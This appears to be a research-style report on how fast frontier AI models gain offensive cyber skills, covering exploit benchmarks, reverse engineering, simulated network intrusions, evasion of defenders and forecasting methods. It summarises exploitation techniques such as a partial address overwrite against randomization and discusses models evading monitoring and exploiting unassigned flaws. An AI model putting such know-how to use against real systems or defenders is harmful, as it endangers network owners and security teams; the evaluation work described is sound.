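| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
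| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Every model could reach the faulty code, which mostly requires reading the patch. The three weakest models triggered some bugs but rarely or never used one to gain control over V8's memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained it fairly often but almost never escaped the sandbox. Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on this benchmark itself, calls that escape a "capability cliff".

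A larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much. Lee and Brumley found that the runs stalled before the turn limit, with widely varying numbers of turns left. In a second set of runs, the testing software prompted models to continue when they stopped early. GPT-5.5 then gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but got past the sandbox on one bug instead of two. The extra persistence helped only inside the sandbox, which suggests that the model lacked a skill needed to get past it.

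Results by type of bug suggest that models other than Mythos Preview failed partly because they lacked knowledge. They did best on certain bugs in WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled code in browsers, where the route from bug to control inside the sandbox is short and well documented. They gained no control from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, where an attacker has to work out how several stages of optimization interact. Mythos Preview exploited bugs of both kinds to run its own code. The test may exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of bug at the triggering stage, because a compiler bug can produce wrong machine code without a crash or any other sign that the benchmark detects.

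The lag in exploiting known bugs closed within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench for Astra, its new general model. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to run its own code.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this version. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original version. The drops from the original scores are hard to interpret because the two versions may count attempts differently. The original counts a model's best results from five attempts. If Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts at every new bug, it would succeed at least once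 in five attempts on about 92% of them. But Astra scored seven times as high as Sol on the newer version, so memorized bugs can't explain its lead.

It is less clear what changed between the two models. Astra scored only 1.4 points higher than Sol on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but it scored 57.9% on command-line work, compared with Sol's 37.3%. This fits the version of the byproduct view that emphasizes autonomy. But the system card describes Astra's training only in general terms and doesn't mention whether it included security tasks.

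### Browsers, kernels and standard defenses

ExploitGym shows how exploit development varies with the target. Userspace programs are ordinary applications and libraries. The Linux kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who takes it over does too. Wang and colleagues first ran all tasks with the main defenses off, then repeated the solved ones with the defenses on. Each cell in the table gives the number of exploits with the defenses off, then with them on.

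| Model | Userspace (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Linux kernel (193 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three strongest models exploited about the same share of V8 tasks as of userspace tasks. Mythos Preview, for example, exploited 21% of each. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace programs, and the models did exploit fewer V8 tasks in total, but there were also far fewer V8 tasks to attempt.

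The kernel is more clearly a separate obstacle. Its memory serves every program on the machine, so other activity keeps disturbing the layout an attacker is trying to arrange. Many kernel flaws also depend on two operations colliding at the right moment, and a crash leaves few clues about what went wrong. Even so, GPT-5.5 produced 22 kernel exploits, up from one for GPT-5.4, which came out less than eleven weeks earlier. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on the kernel while trailing it on the other targets, so exploit development is not a single skill. The increase could reflect kernel-specific training, but a moderate general gain could have the same effect because ExploitGym counts only complete exploits.

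With the defenses on, 29% of Mythos Preview's exploits survived, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's and 6% of GPT-5.4's. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's or GLM-5.1's survived. The defenses widened the gap between strong and weak models. Some of this loss would have occurred even without the defenses, because a model that solves a task once doesn't always solve it again.

The surviving exploits often relied on known weaknesses in the defenses. For example, address randomization typically moves memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes, which leaves the last 12 bits of every address unchanged. An attacker who replaces only the last two bytes of an existing address therefore has to guess just four bits, which works about once in 16 tries. Wang and colleagues saw models use this kind of shortcut. It is described in the public literature, so a model could have learned it without training on security tasks.

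ExploitGym's two-hour limit understates the ability of the strongest models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept completing exploits well after the second hour. Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 exploits within the first half hour, so the extra time did not make up for its lack of skill.

The benchmark also doesn't count successful attacks that exploited a flaw other than the assigned one. This rule excluded 69 of the 226 targets on which Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code, and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. With those attacks included, the two models were nearly level. Other models scored low partly because they didn't fully attempt some tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after concluding that a flaw was unusable.

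Tests that are too easy can also hide a lag. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks in the first comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in exploit development.

By September, Astra could complete the kind of attack that GPT-5.5 had failed to complete in the spring. OpenAI gave it the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 agents at once. Experts supervised the work but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the test build lacked some of the usual defenses, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

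Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have gotten further because it used 64 agents and long runs.

### Programs without source code

Attackers often have only the finished program. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and discards comments and most names and data types. It also merges and reorders code to make the program faster. In the buffer example, a line that rejects any `count` above `MAX_RECORDS` might become an instruction that compares a processor register with 268,435,455, followed by a jump to another address. Someone reading those instructions has to work out that the register holds a count, what the program is counting, and why the limit matters.

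Programmers rarely need to reverse engineer software because they usually have the source code. The skill should be easy to train, though, because an AI developer can compile any open-source program, ask a model what the compiled code does, and check the answer against the source. If models are poor at reverse engineering, it is probably because their developers haven't trained them much on it, not because the data are scarce.

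SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 files compiled from 19 unpublished programs, including network protocols and firmware. A model gets credit for a file only if it meets all six objectives. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gives scores for this test and for two tests of more ordinary work.

| Test | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 73.7% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
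| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 52.6% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 12.5% | 55.9% | 88.0% |

The three models are practically equal at software engineering, but Astra solved seven times as many reverse engineering tasks as Opus 5. Opus 5 also did much worse than Sol on SRE-Bench despite beating it at command-line work, so weak tool use doesn't explain that gap. The obvious remaining explanation is training, since Anthropic says it didn't train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. If the scores are sound, this is some of the strongest evidence that programming skill doesn't automatically produce hacking skill.

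These scores should be treated with caution, however, because they come from a competitor of Anthropic's and count a refused task as a failure. Refusals are plausible in reverse engineering, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mainly of that kind. If Opus 5 refused many of the tasks, its score would be nearly meaningless as a measure of skill.

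The all-or-nothing scoring also widens the gaps between models. If a model were equally likely to meet each objective, independently of the others, the scores would correspond to success rates per objective of about 71% for Opus 5, 91% for Sol and 98% for Astra. Opus 5 would still be well behind, but it would meet most objectives.

With four attempts per task, OpenAI's Sol reached 68.7% and its Astra 99.2%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain the gap. Memorization is also unlikely to explain it, since the benchmark's programs are unpublished. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from solving just over half of these tasks to nearly nine in ten, while their software engineering scores hardly changed.

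### Moving through a network

The individual steps of an attack on a company network are often simple for a system administrator. The hard part is keeping track of findings over many hours and recognizing when a credential from one machine works on another.

AISI uses simulated networks to test how far models get in such an attack. The first three results in the table are as of July 2026, and the fourth is from December.

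| Network | What makes it difficult | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 32 steps across about 20 machines | Several models finished; Opus 5 did so in 8 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower" | An industrial control system | Only Mythos Preview finished, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| "Doing Life" | Basic defenses such as antivirus software | Step 22 of 23 |
| "Zero Energy" | Strong security controls and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra finished in all 12 attempts |

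Models differ in how far they get in the simulation "The Last Ones" before stalling. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The Decoder reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 had nearly completed the whole simulation. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by then, matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck.

AISI says it can't tell from such results whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the leading closed models on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks. That suggests planning was at least part of the problem, although AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

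In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview first failed the "Cooling Tower" range, which seems to test the specialized skill of attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to that equipment. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model finished the range a few weeks afterward, so further training closed this gap without a new model release. AISI doesn't describe what the training contained.

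Token budgets matter more for long attacks than for short ones. Among AISI's narrower tasks, GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest when limited to 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt without the limit. AISI also notes that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets.

AISI built the test network "Zero Energy" with the security company SpecterOps to be much harder than its earlier networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and protective software on the machines. The models started without credentials and had to obtain the main administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research group of systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

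Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, never succeeded. The network used in the test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

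The way the Astra models worked offers some support for both general coding skill and security training as the source of their hacking ability. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A good engineer does the same with an unfamiliar system. But the work also required knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals, some of which an ordinary programmer would never need. Better general problem solving could have let the models use knowledge they already had from public texts. Security training could also have supplied the knowledge, the problem-solving habits or both.

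"Zero Energy" was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Sol failed despite the same advantages, assuming AISI tested it on the same set-up. The comparison between the models is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about real companies' networks.

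### Staying unnoticed

Stealth is the hacking skill least like programming, and it has improved least in the only test that measures it separately. Irregular gives models short challenges in three areas.

| Irregular's short challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

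Astra was much better than Sol at command-line work, reverse engineering and exploitation, but not at evasion. This is evidence against the idea that general progress improves every hacking skill, but it is limited because the three areas have only 22 challenges between them. Yet on CyScenarioBench, which includes defensive monitoring, Astra's success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Either the monitoring there is easy to avoid, or Irregular's evasion challenges measure something that matters little in a longer attack.

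AISI's earlier test networks don't show whether models can evade defenders, because models weren't penalized there for setting off alarms. "Zero Energy" is a harder test because its machines ran protective software, and the models still succeeded. But no person or AI system investigated alerts or cut off the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

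An attack can also go unnoticed because the defenses are poor. AISI reports that when it let agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. Such a product is easy to evade, and AISI also had more advanced monitoring in place. An agent that exploits a misconfiguration through a valid account may look like an ordinary user.

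In exercises with human attackers, the outcome can depend heavily on how defenders respond. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its own team to break into two critical infrastructure organizations. One organization's security team stopped the simulated intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A model that needs 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did on "Zero Energy", would give a team like the first many chances to notice it.

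A bigger token budget could even make models less stealthy by letting them retry more. Retrying helps with exploits and long network attacks, and a thousand failed attempts in a search for flaws cost only money. But on a monitored network, each failed login or scan may raise an alert.

Stealth is also harder to train than the other skills. A program can easily check whether a model has read a secret file, but not whether a human analyst would have become suspicious. A developer could add detection software to the training environment and penalize each alert, but the model might only learn to avoid what that software detects. Training against human analysts would be slow and expensive. Of the skills discussed here, stealth therefore benefits least from ordinary programming practice and automatic checks.

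## Can cyber capability be forecast from general trends?

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview was the only model that regularly escaped the sandbox around V8's memory in a benchmark. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on that benchmark. Companies and governments that have to prepare for such changes would like to know about them a year ahead. If hacking ability is a byproduct of general progress, it is easy to forecast, because general ability rises fairly steadily and many groups measure it. If large gains come from security training, forecasters also need to know what developers are about to train, which developers rarely announce. Published forecasts have correctly predicted that cyber scores would rise, but most underestimated how fast.

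### Measuring a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, made the measure popular with tasks that are mostly software engineering. Researchers collect tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and either time skilled people on them or ask experts for estimates. They run a model on every task and fit a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of length t:

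chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log2(h / t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope β is how much the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls each time the task length doubles. The table below shows the curve for a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6.

| Task length for a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
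| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the task has to be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter than 2 hours. Dividing 2 hours by 2^2.31, or about 5, gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The same model therefore has a 2-hour horizon at 50% success and a 24-minute horizon at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

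The ratio between the two horizons depends on the slope. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do tasks without writing out their reasoning, found a median slope of 1.03. At that slope the 80% horizon is about two fifths of the 50% horizon. On some of the study's benchmarks the slope was close to zero, which means task length hardly affected success and the horizon is mostly noise.

Other curves can fit the same data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. They differ more on long tasks. For a model with a 2-hour horizon, exponential decay gives a 6% chance of success on an 8-hour task, compared with 23% in the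 table. Two curves that fit today's tasks about equally well can therefore give quite different forecasts of when models will manage very long attacks.

Researchers find the trend by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. If the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### Cyber and software doubling times

AISI applied the method to its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

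In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, using the same 80% success rate and roughly the same period. It was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. AISI's cyber doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the cyber and software rates are practically the same.

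Cyber and software capabilities have risen at similar rates, as they would if hacking ability were a byproduct of general coding skill. This makes the software trend a reasonable stand-in for the cyber trend. But the rates would also match if developers had been adding security tasks to training about as fast as coding tasks.

Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group, measured cyber horizons separately with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months between 2019 and early 2026, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. Both models were above the two trend lines, according to *Import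 AI 452*.

| Series | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's results, calculated by AISI | Mostly software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus, recent models | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus, all models | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |

Doubling times for the 50% and 80% success horizons are roughly comparable, because the two horizons grow at the same pace as long as the slope stays the same. AISI's November estimate was 8 months for both. The period measured matters more, since Lyptus's two doubling times from one study differ by a factor of 1.7 because progress was slower before 2024.

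Horizons from different studies are much less comparable than doubling times. Lyptus grew out of an earlier project by Sean Peters, whose *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes and the doubling time at about 5 months. About eight months later, Lyptus's figure for the newest models was just over 3 hours. That is five doublings in eight months, or one every 1.6 months, several times faster than the trend in either study, so most of the difference in horizons must come from the change of method. Peters's *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) lists the single-shot test runs among the clear limitations of the first study.

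General progress also has no single doubling time. *Think Fast* found that the horizon doubles every 373 days on tasks done without written reasoning, and it cites 182 days for METR's tasks, where models can use tools and reason at length. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks cover different subjects, but a forecaster who used the slower series would expect the cyber horizon to double about once a year. Long software tasks done with tools are the better guide because they require much of the same persistence as an attack.

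### Looking a year ahead

Small differences in doubling time quickly lead to large differences in the forecast horizon. The table extends each trend from a horizon of 2 hours, assuming its doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.4 hours | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |
| 5.7 months | 4.1 hours | 8.6 hours | 37 hours |
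| 4.7 months | 4.8 hours | 11.7 hours | 69 hours |
| 4.2 months | 5.4 hours | 14.5 hours | 105 hours |

The fastest trend is ahead of the slowest by a factor of 1.6 after six months, about 2.6 after a year, and 6.6 after two years. Within a single winter, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months, which moves the one-year forecast from most of a working day to about a day and a half.

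The longer forecasts also go beyond what the available tests can measure. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. AISI therefore can't measure how quickly the model's success would decline on longer tasks, and its estimate for the model has a very wide upper margin of error.

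METR's method works because each doubling of the time a task takes humans has so far made it harder for models by a fairly regular amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's trend, argues that this pattern is not guaranteed to continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. A 200-hour task might be much harder for a model than a 100-hour one, or barely harder if it mostly consists of more of the same work. Steady improvement in the models could then appear as a sudden stall or jump in the time horizon.

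### From a general score to a cyber score

Another kind of forecast predicts a model's score on a cyber test from a measure of its general ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out how to do this with existing models, without training new ones. They collected 77 models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, which reflects general ability, captured nearly 80%.

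The method then links training compute to ability, and ability to the test of interest. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the combined scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power. For any harder test, Ruan and colleagues fit

log-odds of success = a + b1·S1 + b2·S2 + b3·S3

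where S1 to S3 are a model's three combined scores and the other numbers are the same for all models. They fit the equation on weak models and check it on strong ones.

The equation predicted scores well on two collections of tasks in which models act as agents. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' results to accurately predict the score of GPT-4, then one of the best models available. Programming had a large weight in both predictions, as the byproduct view would lead us to expect for hacking too. But the agent tests did not focus on security, and only the strongest tenth of the models tested were held back to check the predictions. The equation could also miss the effect of security training, because if a developer trains a skill that none of the standard tests measure, S1 to S3 and the prediction stay the same.

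Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a forecast for Cybench, a cyber test. They first compared six methods on older data from 38 models and six general benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
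| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Chatbot Arena rates models by having people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Pimpale and colleagues used this rating because nearly every leading model has one, although the combined benchmark score did slightly better. They used release dates rather than training compute, which most leading companies no longer disclose. Their forecast extends the linear trend in ratings over time, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the expected rating into a Cybench score.

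Pimpale and colleagues made two versions of their forecast. The low-elicitation version used only their own runs, in which a model had a command line, Python and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation version added the best publicly reported results. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

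Models improved faster than forecast. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved an average of 82% of the tasks in a single attempt. Anthropic gave it standard penetration-testing tools and left out one of the 40 tasks, so the high-elicitation forecast of 66% is the fairer comparison. Interpolating between the forecast's two points on its S-shaped curve puts 82% at around July 2026, about 17 months after the paper's publication, but Opus 4.5 was released only nine months after it.

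The forecast date for 90% was also too late. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at the first attempt. That was eight months before the best guess and at the very start of the interval. Opus 4.6 had reached about 100% in February, although AI World gives that result for up to 30 attempts per task. If its single attempts also succeeded more than 90% of the time, 90% was reached before the interval began.

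The low-elicitation forecast is harder to check because few people still test leading models with such basic tools. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists 55% for Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Anthropic's figure for that model is 60%. If the conditions behind the 55% were similar to those Pimpale and colleagues used, models reached the level forecast for January about four months early.

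Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that improved through more pretraining, and they did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering. Their backtests covered periods as short as two months, so they had little evidence of how well the method works a year ahead. Some of the later gain could also come from models memorizing solutions.

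Security training could also explain part of the error. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5's cyber results were within what it expected from better coding and longer reasoning, which supports the byproduct view. But in the same document, it wrote that it had been working to improve capabilities for detecting and preventing cyberattacks. It didn't say whether that work involved training, or whether any of it carried over to capture-the-flag tasks. Forecasts based on general ratings can't account for such work.

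### What breaks the link

A test stops being useful for forecasts when most models reach its ceiling, which happens quickly in security. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, the leading model scored 80.4% in November 2026. MiMo V2.6 Flash, which cost $0.05 per test, scored 75.4%, and Gemini 4 Argon, which cost $5.11, scored 77.9%. With scores this close, even a large difference in general ability would barely change the predicted score. As with Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the models may be about equally good, or the remaining tasks may be too hard for all of them.

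A fixed token budget can also lower a model's measured horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high horizon depends on those tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

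Newer models gain more from a higher token limit, so raising the limit makes the trend steeper. At 50 million tokens, AISI found the trend for models released over the preceding year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. The close match between AISI's cyber figure and METR's software figure therefore depends partly on the test settings. The two might differ noticeably if both groups allowed their models as many tokens as they could use.

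Lyptus's results depend on the budget in the same way. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. This may overstate the effect of the larger budget, because a second try would have raised the success rate somewhat even without the extra tokens. On Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that even Opus 4.8 had clear room to improve as the spending limit rose. A test that is saturated at one budget can still be informative at a lower one.

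Attackers don't have to keep to a tester's token limit, and AISI reports that a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Forecasts of what criminals could do should therefore start from the higher budget. The lower budget is still needed to compare models over the years, because older models can't use more tokens.

General scores don't reliably predict a particular model's cyber capability, because models receive different amounts of targeted security training. Nobody could have predicted from general scores how far Opus 5 would trail Mythos 5 at exploitation, or how much better GPT-5.5-Cyber would do than GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Forecasts of the best available model's hacking ability are less affected, because past trends already include whatever security training the leading developers were doing. Those forecasts become inaccurate when developers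 start doing much more security training or deliberately do less, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

### Why long attacks arrive suddenly

The last problem is that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates progress over time, just as it exaggerates differences between models. This would happen even if hacking ability rose exactly in step with general ability. In a 32-step attack like "The Last Ones", if each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9^32, or about 3%. At 98% per step, the probability is 0.98^32, or about 52%.

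| Success per step | Whole attack completed | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A test of single steps would show a modest gain, from 90% to 98%. On the hypothetical benchmark used earlier to explain the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has a slope of 0.2, that gain requires about 8.5 points of general ability, or seven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Over those seven months, the whole attack goes from rarely working to working about half the time, even though the model's general ability has grown no faster than usual.

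The third column rises much more evenly than the second, so partial progress is easier to forecast than completion. A forecaster who had recorded only complete attacks would have had only zeros and no trend to extend. ExploitBench's flags are useful for the same reason.

Real steps are not independent. By the calculation, a model that averages 22 steps should complete the whole attack in about 46% of attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in AISI's first tests and finished 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and should have finished about 20% of attempts, but it finished none. Samples this small could differ from the calculation by chance, but both results are lower than predicted, as they would be if a few steps were much harder than the rest.

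A single hard step can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of an attack's 32 steps and 5% of the time at the other. It completes the attack in just under 4% of attempts, about as often as a model that succeeds at every step 90% of the time. But improving on the 31 easy steps can never raise its completion rate above 5%. If the hard step needs specialized knowledge, such as how to escape V8's sandbox, better general reliability won't help much, while security training on that one step could raise the completion rate more than tenfold.

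Retries have the opposite effect. An agent that notices a failure can often try again. If it gets a second try at each step with the same chance of success, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole attack succeeds 72% of the time instead of 3%. This is one way a larger token budget can turn near-total failure into regular success, and it may help explain why no model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Retries don't help when a failed step alerts the defenders or permanently crashes the target.

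### Which forecasts are usable

General trends predict the average success of the best models on a broad set of short cyber tasks reasonably well, as long as the test isn't saturated and the token budget stays the same. They can be trusted up to about six months ahead, because over that time the plausible doubling times give similar forecasts and a single unexpected model causes limited error. A one-year forecast is accurate to within a factor of two or three. Longer forecasts mostly reflect which doubling time the forecaster picked, and hardly any tasks are long enough to check them against.

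So far, forecasts have underestimated the pace of cyber progress. AISI's doubling time fell by about two fifths in three months, and the next models beat even the new trend. Cybench scores rose about twice as fast as Pimpale and colleagues expected. These cases come from one period of unusually rapid progress, and if general ability improved more slowly, forecasts would instead be too early. For now, though, people preparing for an attack capability should plan for it to arrive sooner than a general trend predicts.

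Full exploits and completed network attacks are much harder to predict than average scores. General trends give at best a warning that models are close to achieving them, and only if testers publish partial results. The trends are also little help in predicting how models of similar general ability will compare, because that depends on training decisions that developers don't disclose. AISI adds that its trend can't show when models will reach any particular threshold or how well they will do against defended systems.

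For open-weight models, a simpler method is to use their lag behind the best closed models, which requires no general index. That lag is four to seven months on cyber tasks, shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Lyptus estimated it at 5.7 months for GLM-5, an open-weight model from early 2026. The abilities of today's best closed models are therefore a fair forecast of what anyone will be able to download in about half a year. This forecast could fail if the developers of open-weight models began to leave out security training, or if closed models' recent gains turn out to depend on training that others can't easily copy.

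## Can cyber capability be held back without weakening programming?

A developer that wants a model to be good at programming but bad at hacking can try three approaches. It can leave security tasks out of training, as Anthropic says it did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It can try to remove hacking ability by filtering the training data, making the model unlearn it, or training against it. Or it can leave the ability in place and block people from using it.

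| Kind of restraint | What the model can still do | Does it protect a model that anyone can download? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out security tasks | Whatever hacking general training brings | Yes, until someone adds the training |
| Removing ability | Less than before, if the removal worked | Partly, because further training can restore some of it |
| Blocking use | Everything, for anyone the block doesn't stop | No |

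### The attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after it announced Mythos Preview. It described the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. It also wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities.

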